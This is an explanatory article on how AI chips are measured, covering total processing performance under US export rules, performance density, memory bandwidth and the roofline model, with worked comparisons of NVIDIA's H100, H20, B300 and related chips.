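# Measuring AI chips: processing power, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth

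## What is being measured, and who measures it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Three figures describe most of what it can do. Processing power is the rate at which it calculates, memory bandwidth is the rate at which it moves data to and from its own memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Governments use these figures to decide which chips companies may export and to whom. Researchers combine them with sales data to estimate how much AI computing capacity a country or a company has.

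AI chips are usually compared with the H100, a data-centre chip that the US company NVIDIA announced in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers for the H100 SXM, the version for servers of four or eight chips. This version has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second and can exchange 900 gigabytes (billion bytes) a second with other chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's own type of link.

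Each figure limits a different part of the work. The arithmetic rate limits how fast the chip can calculate once it has the data. Memory bandwidth limits how fast the data arrives. At 3.35 terabytes a second, the H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once, and if the calculations take less time than that, the arithmetic units sit idle for the rest. Interconnect bandwidth limits how well several chips can share one job. NVIDIA's figure of 900 gigabytes a second is the total for both directions. At 450 gigabytes a second each way, copying the full contents of one chip's memory to a neighbour takes about 0.18 seconds, more than seven times as long as reading them locally.

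The figures for processing power, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth are all theoretical maxima. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the specifications of 102 NVIDIA chips and warns that real programs may never reach the published peaks. It uses the peaks anyway because they can be compared across products and years and let an analyst examine each part of a chip separately.

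### Operations, bits and bytes

An operation is a single addition or multiplication, so working out 3 × 4 + 5 takes two. AI models need enormous numbers of multiply-accumulates, in which a multiplication is followed by an addition to a running total. Manufacturers state how many trillions of operations a chip can complete per second as TOPS, or as TFLOPS when the numbers are in floating-point format (the computer's version of scientific notation). A 1 TFLOPS chip could add a trillion pairs of floating-point numbers in a second.

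Bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and 16 bits can distinguish 65,536. A byte is eight bits, so a 16-bit number fills two bytes. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training. At 16 bits each, they fill 140 gigabytes and need at least two H100s. At 8 bits each, they fill 70 gigabytes and fit into one H100 with little room left.

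Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but the chip processes them faster. On the H100, moving from 16 to 8 bits halves the storage and doubles the rate of calculation (NVIDIA, 2022). A rate of operations therefore means little without the bit length. The US legal measure, total processing performance (TPP), accounts for this by multiplying the rate by the bit length.

Copying a figure from a datasheet can also overstate a chip's processing power. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's table, the rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second assumes sparsity and is half as high without it. Sparsity here means that at least two numbers in every group of four neighbouring numbers are zero, which the hardware exploits to run faster. Many programs do not have data in that pattern. Epoch AI counts only "dense" operations, which assume no such zeros, and so do the US export rules, according to the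 Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET). On that basis the H100 SXM performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

Even the name "H100" is somewhat ambiguous, because NVIDIA has sold several products under it. The table lists three of them, with arithmetic rates halved to remove the speedup from sparsity. The NVL column comes from NVIDIA's product page and the other two from the datasheet.

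| | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 990 | 757 | 836 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 1,513 | 1,671 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 94 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 3.9 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s |

The H100 NVL calculates about 16 per cent more slowly than the SXM but reads its memory about 16 per cent faster, so which is better depends on the job. An inventory that lists only "1,000 H100s" leaves up to a quarter of the processing power and nearly half of the memory bandwidth in doubt.

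### The parts of the chip

The processor is an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon with 80 billion transistors. Most of the AI arithmetic happens in its Tensor Cores, units that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. The SXM version has 528 of them, four in each of 132 processing blocks that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors.

Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how first-generation Tensor Cores achieved high processing rates. In one tick of the chip's clock, each core multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third grid to the result. The product has 16 entries, each requiring four multiply-accumulates, for a total of 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 operations, per tick. Later generations work on bigger grids. A chip's peak rate is the number of cores times the operations each performs per tick times the number of ticks per second. NVIDIA calculates this rate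 using the "boost" clock, which is faster than the chip's base setting.

The full silicon design has 144 processing blocks, but the SXM product has 132 and the PCIe product has 114. CSET points out that manufacturers often cut down a chip during testing and packaging, so the finished package performs worse than the bare silicon. Datasheet figures describe the finished product.

The H100 has 50 megabytes of shared cache on the processor itself, which holds data the arithmetic units use repeatedly. All other data is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100 has five stacks of these memory chips, which sit beside the processor in the same package and connect to it over a very wide path. Cheaper accelerators and gaming cards use GDDR, a slower type of memory. Memory capacity, measured in bytes, is how much data the memory can hold, and it sets the minimum number of chips a model needs.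 Memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, is how fast that data can move to the processor.

The H100's external links also differ in speed. NVLink connects it to other NVIDIA chips. PCIe, a slower standard connection, links it to the server's ordinary processor and to network cards at 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. NVIDIA designed a switch system that extends NVLink to as many as 256 chips across several servers. Larger clusters also need a data-centre network such as InfiniBand.

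### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. The software gives the model the words "Paris is the capital of", compares the model's prediction with "France" and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next prediction closer. It repeats this over an immense quantity of text. Developers of large models divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging their adjustments, so interconnect bandwidth matters a lot in training.

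Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. For a language model it has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, for example a fifty-page contract and a request to summarize it. The chip can apply every parameter it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so the arithmetic rate tends to be the limit. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for each new token and does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth tends to be the limit, at least when the chip serves few users at a time.

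How much faster one chip is than another at inference depends on the mix of its two phases, processing the prompt and generating the answer. NVIDIA advertised the H100 as having up to 30 times the inference performance of its predecessor, the A100. According to the footnote, that figure was a projection for a chatbot with 530 billion parameters, a 128-token prompt and a 20-token answer. The two clusters compared also had different networks. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is only about 3.2 times as fast as the A100.

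### Who uses the figures

Export-control agencies need the most exact definitions, since a company's right to sell a product can depend on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets requirements for companies that want case-by-case review of a licence to export certain AI chips to China or Macau. They must state each chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch. According to CSET, the Biden administration framed the wider system in 2023 as a way to limit China's ability to use large-scale AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

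Researchers who estimate holdings usually know a chip's specifications but have to work out how many of the chips exist and where they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, infers sales from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts the total across different types of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Epoch AI says it is interested in what the total implies for AI progress and for society, because the stock of chips affects how much research the field can do and how many models it can train and deploy.

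The third group is people who propose international agreements on AI. An agreement that limits computing capacity, or requires its parties to declare it, needs a unit to express that capacity and a way for inspectors to check it. The unit also has to work for chips that rival countries design separately, with different number formats and different balances between calculation and memory, so one that suits only NVIDIA's products would be of little use.

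Nearly all of these people begin with numbers that the chip's designer has published. Del Sozzo and colleagues relied mainly on NVIDIA's documents, but found those for the newest generations less complete than the older ones and had to infer some values, for instance from the number of computing units and the clock speed. According to CSET, foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, also rely mainly on what the customer tells them, because they lack the technology to screen an incoming design file for its processing performance. For the exports it covers, BIS's January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, to confirm the stated specifications before shipment, though the laboratory may test a sample of each batch.

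### Three questions

People use chip figures to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a particular chip is powerful. They can answer this from its specifications if they agree on the number format, how to treat sparsity and what counts as one chip.

Measuring how much capacity someone holds is harder. It requires a count of chips, a figure for each, and a method for adding unlike chips together. Adding up processing power treats two chips as equal to one that is twice as fast, whatever their memory or links. The meaning of "holding" is also unclear. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, so its total can include unused chips in a warehouse. The owner of a data centre may also rent all of it to a company on another continent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that case in November 2026 with a rule on remote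 access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the processing performance a restricted company can access, within one data centre or across several that share workloads. The rule does not depend on who owns the chips.

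A further question is how much the capacity matters for a country's military, economy or position in AI research. Under the January rule, BIS asks for each product's specifications and the number of units already shipped within the United States, and one of its stated aims is to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Whether a given number of chips brings a country closer to exceeding US capabilities also depends on its software, engineers, electricity supply and what it chooses to run, none of which are covered by a chip's datasheet. Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful metric for AI chips, but also an imperfect proxy for what they deliver in practice. CSET judged it "an open question" how far the 2023 controls would slow China's military use of AI.

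## Processing power: how total processing performance is calculated

US export rules measure a chip's processing power as total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in a technical note to classification 3A090, the entry on the US control list that covers AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a short correction to an earlier rule, reprints the entry in full. The formula is:

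TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The exporter calculates the product for each processing unit on the chip and adds the results.

The H100 SXM can perform 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on dense 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. People normally quote the number without a unit.

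The definition has stayed the same through several changes to the rules that use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) referred to the same technical note in its January rule on exports to China. The November rule on remote access sets its limit at 12,000,000 TPP, according to the National Law Review. The news site TechCrunch put that limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 TPP per chip gives 758, so TechCrunch's figure is consistent with the formula.

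### Multiply-accumulates and the factor of two

A multiply-accumulate computes D = A × B + C. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the 2 in the formula to the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on datasheets. So 2 × MacTOPS is normally the same as the manufacturer's published TOPS or TFLOPS figure, which for the H100 SXM is 989.5 without the speedup from sparsity. A calculation that starts from the published figure therefore leaves out the 2, because doubling that figure would incorrectly give the H100 a TPP of 31,664.

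Counting multiply-accumulates makes sense because they make up most of the computation in AI models. A neural network layer produces one output value by multiplying each of its inputs by a parameter and adding up the products. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 multiply-accumulates per output, and it may have thousands of outputs.

The original rule of October 2022 was vaguer because it multiplied bits by TOPS without defining an "operation". Exporters complained, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published their comments with its replies. One commenter wrote that the industry had no consistent definition of "operation". Another feared that the rule's mention of bit-manipulation operations could cover any kind of data processing. A third asked how to treat programmable chips, which cannot calculate until someone configures them. The agency accepted that the calculation was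 ambiguous. It considered compiling a practitioner's guide, but decided to rewrite the definition instead.

CSET describes TPP as extremely similar to the 2022 metric, with more detail to help companies comply. But that detail narrows what counts. TPP excludes operations such as exponentials and comparisons, which AI models also need, and the work of graphics chips' separate units for textures and for tracing rays of light.

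### Multiplying by bit length

The bit length in the formula is that of the largest input to the multiplication, regardless of the size of the running total. NVIDIA's first Tensor Cores, for example, multiplied 16-bit numbers and could add the products to a 32-bit total, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The bit length of that operation is 16. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number directly by a 16-bit number, the bit length is also 16.

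The technical note doesn't explain why the rate is multiplied by bit length, but on the H100 this gives the same result for 16-bit and 8-bit operations. The chip performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 989.5 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both equal 15,832. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper critical of the export controls, gives the A100's Tensor Core rates as 156 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each rate by its bit length again gives the same result, 4,992.

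Without the weighting by bit length, a manufacturer could quadruple a chip's apparent power by quoting its speed in a different number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues find this problem in "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of progress in NVIDIA's chips. The claim is based on comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, and the resulting estimate of progress is nearly double the researchers' own.

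The two products match only if halving the bit length exactly doubles the rate, which the hardware doesn't guarantee. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes sixteen single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. Binary multipliers follow roughly the same pattern, so halving the bit length shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. The wiring that carries the numbers shrinks only by about half. The rate usually doubles, but a designer who wants more speed at low bit lengths can often find space on the chip for it.

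NVIDIA's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations, so its TPP is 36,000 at either bit length. The B300 has about the same 8-bit rate, but its 4-bit rate is about 14,000 trillion, more than three times as high. Multiplying each B300 rate, in trillions, by its bit length gives 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

Under the technical note, exporters must use the highest value in such cases. CSET describes this as calculating the result for every bit length the chip supports, in both integer and floating-point formats, and choosing the largest. The B300's TPP is therefore 56,000.

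This choice affects comparisons between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, and use that ratio as the performance gap between the chips US buyers can get and those NVIDIA can export. At 8 bits the ratio is only about 2.3, so the gap is much smaller for a developer who trains a model in 8-bit arithmetic. The TPP ratio can also understate the gap. A developer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers can use all 14,000 trillion operations a second on the B300. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so it has to run the same model at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a seventh of the rate.

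### Which rate and which units

Under the technical note, exporters are to use the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. In the note's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion integer operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations a second at 16 bits. Relying on brochures makes the calculation simple enough for anyone to repeat, but if the manufacturer misstates or understates the rate, the TPP will be wrong too.

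Adding up the processing units usually takes no extra calculation, because the published rate already covers the whole chip. The H100 SXM's 528 Tensor Cores each contribute about 30 TPP, for a total of 15,832. Analysts leave out the H100's CUDA Cores, the general-purpose arithmetic units beside the Tensor Cores, although a literal reading of the instruction to sum over all units might include them. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, use each chip's peak rate, which usually comes from the Tensor Cores alone.

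Total processing performance (TPP) depends on how much hardware is counted as one chip. Many recent processors consist of several dies, separate pieces of silicon joined inside one package. NVIDIA moved to this design with the generation that includes the B200 and B300. CSET explains that an exporter has to calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. A package with two dies of 3,000 TPP each has a TPP of 6,000, and so does a board with two separately packaged chips of 3,000 each.

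In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security described 3A090 as a control on the performance of a single chip and contrasted it with adjusted peak performance, an older measure in the export rules that covers a computer with many chips. This description is consistent with CSET's account only because the regulations define "integrated circuit" so broadly that several packages bonded to one board can count as a single item.

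### Dense and sparse rates

TPP uses only dense rates, which leave out the sparsity speedup that NVIDIA's Tensor Cores have offered since 2020.

Suppose four parameters are 3, 0, 0 and 5, and their inputs are 2, 7, 1 and 4. Dense arithmetic multiplies all four pairs and adds the products to get 6 + 0 + 0 + 20 = 26. Sparse hardware stores only the 3 and the 5, along with their positions, and gets the same answer with two multiplications. The manufacturer still counts four multiply-accumulates, because the original problem had four. The published rate therefore doubles, although the hardware performs no more multiplications per second than it does in dense arithmetic.

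The technical note states that the TPP of a chip that supports both dense and sparse computation is its dense value, but does not explain why. The rule makes sense because a program gets the higher sparse rate only if someone has prepared the model to have zeros in the right pattern. The hardware also supports sparsity only at certain bit lengths, and chips from before 2020 do not support it. If sparse rates counted, adding the feature would double a chip's TPP without making it faster for most users.

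### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in 2023 because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by buying a larger number of smaller chips with the same total processing power.

Dividing a chip into smaller ones does not change its density. If NVIDIA could cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a quarter of the TPP (3,958) and a quarter of the area. Joining dies does not change density either, because two identical dies in one package have twice the TPP and twice the area of one.

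The applicable area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. According to CSET, that typically means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. Thea Kendler, then an Assistant Secretary of Commerce, clarified in a November 2023 briefing that the whole area of such a die counts, including its caches, but that separate memory stacks do not count, even when they are in the same package.

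The H100's applicable area is the processor's full 814 square millimetres, including the 12 processing blocks that the SXM version does not use. Its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. If NVIDIA enabled all 144 blocks at the same clock speed, the TPP would rise to about 17,270 and the density to 21.2.

When a package contains different kinds of dies, its performance density depends on which dies count towards the applicable area. A hypothetical package has a 400-square-millimetre processor with a TPP of 4,000, a 200-square-millimetre die that handles the external connections, and four memory stacks. If the connection die is made on an older, planar process, only the processor counts, and the density is 4,000 ÷ 400 = 10. If it is made on a 12-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, the applicable area is 600 square millimetres and the density falls to 6.7, although the package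 calculates just as fast. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable area, and the technical note does not specify its density.

### Values for eight chips

The table gives the TPP of six NVIDIA chips, one from AMD and one from Huawei. The values for the B300 and H20 are calculated from ratios reported by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The H200 and H20 use the same processor silicon as the H100, so the density of each of the three is its TPP divided by 814 square millimetres. The A100's processor has an area of 826 square millimetres.

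| Chip | Basis | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| NVIDIA H200 | Same peak rates as the H100 SXM | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| NVIDIA H20 | B300 ÷ 23.6 | about 2,370 | about 2.9 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 9,000 × 4 | about 36,000 | – |
| NVIDIA B300 | 3.54 × H200 | about 56,000 | – |
| AMD MI325X | Bureau of Industry and Security's example of a chip below 21,000 | under 21,000 | – |
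| Huawei Ascend 910C | Slightly less powerful than the H200 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | under 15,832 | – |

The other versions of the H100 have lower values. The PCIe version has a TPP of about 12,100 and a density of 14.9, and the NVL version has a TPP of about 13,370 and a density of 16.4.

TPP can be calculated from a brochure alone, but density also requires the die area, which manufacturers do not always publish. This is why the last column contains dashes. For the same reason, CSET could not calculate the density of some of the more than 100 chips it analysed after the 2023 rule.

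CSET calls performance density a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since better designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations into the same area. But the H20 has less than half the performance density of the A100, even though NVIDIA makes it with a newer process. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly for export and reduced its arithmetic rate without reducing the size of the silicon. Density is a reasonable guide to manufacturing technology when the designer wants the chip to be as fast as possible, but not when the designer deliberately limits its speed.

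### When the TPP is unknown

A foundry may have a customer's design file but no reliable figure for the finished chip's TPP. So when a foundry or packaging company wants to export a chip made with an advanced process, the rules require it to presume that the chip is among the most tightly controlled. A designer that the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved or authorized can overcome this presumption by stating the chip's TPP and performance density.

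The 2025 text also allows a cruder test based on the number of transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die would have an estimated 25 billion transistors. A finished package with fewer than 30 billion can overcome the presumption if the foundry itself, or an approved company, did the packaging. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion. Few designs fill the silicon completely, so the estimate may be well above the true count. In borderline cases, the rules let foundries use design software to get a closer figure.

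Transistor counts are much less informative than TPP because they include caches and control circuits and do not depend on clock speed. An H20 and an H100 have the same silicon, so an estimate based on transistor count would be the same for both, although their TPPs differ by a factor of nearly seven. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the options for overcoming the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

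### What the formula leaves out

TPP does not include memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize the controls on single chips for this omission, since memory size and bandwidth matter a great deal for AI. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the common version of the H100. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. That is five times the TPP ratio, so by "performance" they cannot mean peak arithmetic.

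The speed of the links between chips does not affect TPP either. After the 2022 rule, NVIDIA sold the A800 and H800 in China. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these chips' processors as basically identical to those of the A100 and H100, with slower external connections. A thousand H800s would have the same total TPP as a thousand H100s but would take longer to exchange data in a large training run.

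Because only the highest value counts, TPP also does not show how fast a chip is in its other number formats. This matters most for scientific simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues put AMD's MI355X 12 per cent ahead of NVIDIA's B300 in 16-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, the AMD chip is about 63 times as fast. When NVIDIA reduced the H800's 64-bit rate, the chip's TPP stayed the same. TPP measures peak AI arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how useful a chip would be for work such as simulating airflow around a missile.

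TPP also leaves out electricity and price. The MI355X has a power rating 1.27 times that of the B300, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could run fewer MI355Xs than B300s, whatever their TPP. Price can change a comparison even more. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it offers only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. A buyer limited to H20s can make up part of the difference by buying more of them, but would need more space, power and networking.

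TPP is a peak rate, and real programs run slower than that. If a program reaches 40 per cent of the peak on one chip and 20 per cent on another with twice the TPP, it runs equally fast on both.

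## Memory bandwidth: how fast a chip can reach its data

US rules measure memory bandwidth as "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the standard working memory of computers and includes the HBM in data-centre chips and the GDDR in gaming cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule defines the term as the combined bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, between a chip and its DRAM, whether that memory is inside or outside the chip's package. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review for China only if its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its TPP is below 21,000.

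Some chips can also read memory that belongs to another device. The bandwidth to any piece of DRAM counts towards either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but not both. Suppose a chip reads its own HBM at 4,000 gigabytes a second and a neighbouring processor's memory at 400 gigabytes a second over an external link. Its total DRAM bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second if the exporter has already included the link in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and 4,400 if not. HBM in the chip's own package always counts as memory, because the definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes connections within a package.

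The choice between them can matter because the January rule limits total DRAM bandwidth but only requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth. In principle, a designer could stay under the 6,500 limit by putting some of the memory behind an external link.

The definition also covers only DRAM, so it excludes the caches on the processor, which use a faster type of memory called SRAM. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add external DRAM. They recommend research on stacks of flash memory, which could hold about ten times as much as HBM and deliver roughly 1,600 gigabytes a second per stack. Flash is not DRAM, so under the rule's wording a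 chip that read its model from such stacks could have a high effective bandwidth but a low official one.

### Bandwidth and capacity

The bandwidth of a memory stack is the number of data pins times the data rate of each pin. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has 1,024 pins that can each carry up to 6.4 gigabits a second. Multiplying these and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 819 gigabytes a second. The H100 SXM has five stacks, which could deliver 4,096 gigabytes a second at that rate. Its bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes a second, so NVIDIA runs the pins at about 5.2 gigabits a second. A stack's capacity depends instead on how many memory dies it contains and how much each die holds.

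Two chips can have the same capacity but different bandwidths. The SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 both hold 80 gigabytes, but the SXM can read all of it in 24 milliseconds, while the PCIe takes 40.

Too little bandwidth makes a job slow, while too little capacity can prevent it from running at all. For example, the parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B fill about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models. The model fits on an 80-gigabyte H100 but not on a 40-gigabyte A100, however fast the A100's memory is. Training needs much more memory than inference. With Adam, a common method for adjusting parameters, the training state takes 16 bytes per parameter (Yang, Li and Wen, *CTRL*, 2026). A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes for training, although the parameters alone fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits.

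The January rule limits memory bandwidth but not capacity, which exporters only have to report.

### The roofline model

Whether memory bandwidth or processing power limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. The roofline model combines the three quantities:

Attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

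On a graph of speed against intensity, the result is a line that slopes upward until it meets a flat roof at the chip's break-even intensity, or machine balance. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates this for an ordinary computer processor that performs about a trillion operations a second and reads 50 gigabytes a second from memory. Its break-even intensity is 20 operations per byte. A program that performs 4 operations per byte can run at no more than 200 billion operations a second, a fifth of the peak.

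The H100 SXM can perform 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory each second, so computation and memory reads take equal time at 295 operations per byte. Using the sparse rate in NVIDIA's datasheet would give 591.

The figures for the H20 are second-hand. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer (username 12150073) could find only unofficial specifications, and a reply referred the buyer to the sales team. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 96 gigabytes of HBM3 and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second. The arithmetic rate implies a TPP of 2,368, which agrees with the roughly 2,370 calculated from the ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues. The H20's capacity and bandwidth are both about a fifth higher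 than the H100's, which would be consistent with NVIDIA adding a sixth memory stack to the H100's five. Its break-even intensity is 148 ÷ 4.0, or 37 operations per byte.

A program with an intensity of 100 would run at the H20's full 148 trillion operations a second. It would reach 335 trillion on the H100, about a third of that chip's peak. The H100 would be 2.3 times as fast, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high.

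Break-even intensities have risen because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. *PAT* (2025), a paper on faster decoding, puts the break-even intensity at 139 for the V100 (2017) and 312 for the B200. Most of that rise had happened by the H100, which was at 295. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. They calculate that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make.

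### Decode for one user

Llama 2 70B takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and the chip has to read all 70 to produce one token for one user. The H100 reads at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens a second. The H20 reads at most 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit is about 57. The H20's limit is 19 per cent higher, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

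The arithmetic takes very little of that time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations for the whole model. At their peak 8-bit rates, the H100 can do these in 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 in 0.47. Reading the parameters takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. With 140 billion operations for 70 billion bytes, the arithmetic intensity is only 2 operations per byte.

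Before the H20 went into mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) claimed in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of NVIDIA's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. That is close to the 19 per cent expected from bandwidth alone.

The limits of 48 and 57 assume full theoretical memory bandwidth and no other delays. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the theoretical limits of decode, also models the time that chips spend waiting for one another, which a single-chip roofline omits. Software techniques such as speculative decoding can raise the limits. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so reading the parameters once can yield more than one token.

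### Decode for many users

A company that serves many users can process their requests in a batch. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every answer in the batch, so arithmetic intensity rises in proportion to the number of answers. The table gives the maximum total tokens per second across all users for the same 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. It counts only the memory traffic from reading parameters.

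| Answers in the batch | H100 SXM | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 16 | 766 | 914 |
| 44 | 2,106 | 2,114 |
| 64 | 3,063 | 2,114 |
| 295 | 14,118 | 2,114 |

The H20 reaches its peak arithmetic rate at a batch of 37 answers, and the H100 at about 295. These batch sizes equal the chips' break-even intensities at 16 bits, because a 16-bit model needs one operation per byte for each answer in the batch. Storing the model at 8 bits doubles both the operations per byte and the chip's peak rate, so the break-even batch stays the same. The H100 is faster from 45 answers upward, and at about 295 its lead equals the full ratio of the two chips' TPP.

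The attention cache makes such large batches hard to reach. A language model refers back to all the earlier tokens when it generates a new one, so the software caches intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 0.7 gigabytes for a 2,000-token prompt and a 128-token answer.

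Every answer normally has its own cache, so although the chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch, it must read each answer's cache separately. A larger batch means more cache to read at each step, so each user's answer appears more slowly. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes this as each answer getting a smaller share of the memory bandwidth. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a chatbot's standard instructions, the *PAT* software recovers some of the lost speed by reading the shared part of the cache fewer times. Some newer models compress the cache instead.

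The caches also take up memory. After storing the model, an H100 has about 10 gigabytes left, enough for 14 caches of 0.7 gigabytes, and an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for 37. With prompts of this length, a single H100 runs out of memory well before the 45 answers at which it would overtake the H20. If both chips run the largest batch that fits, and the caches are full, the roofline limit is about 590 tokens a second for the H100 and 1,540 for the H20. Here the H20 benefits much more from its larger memory than from its higher bandwidth.

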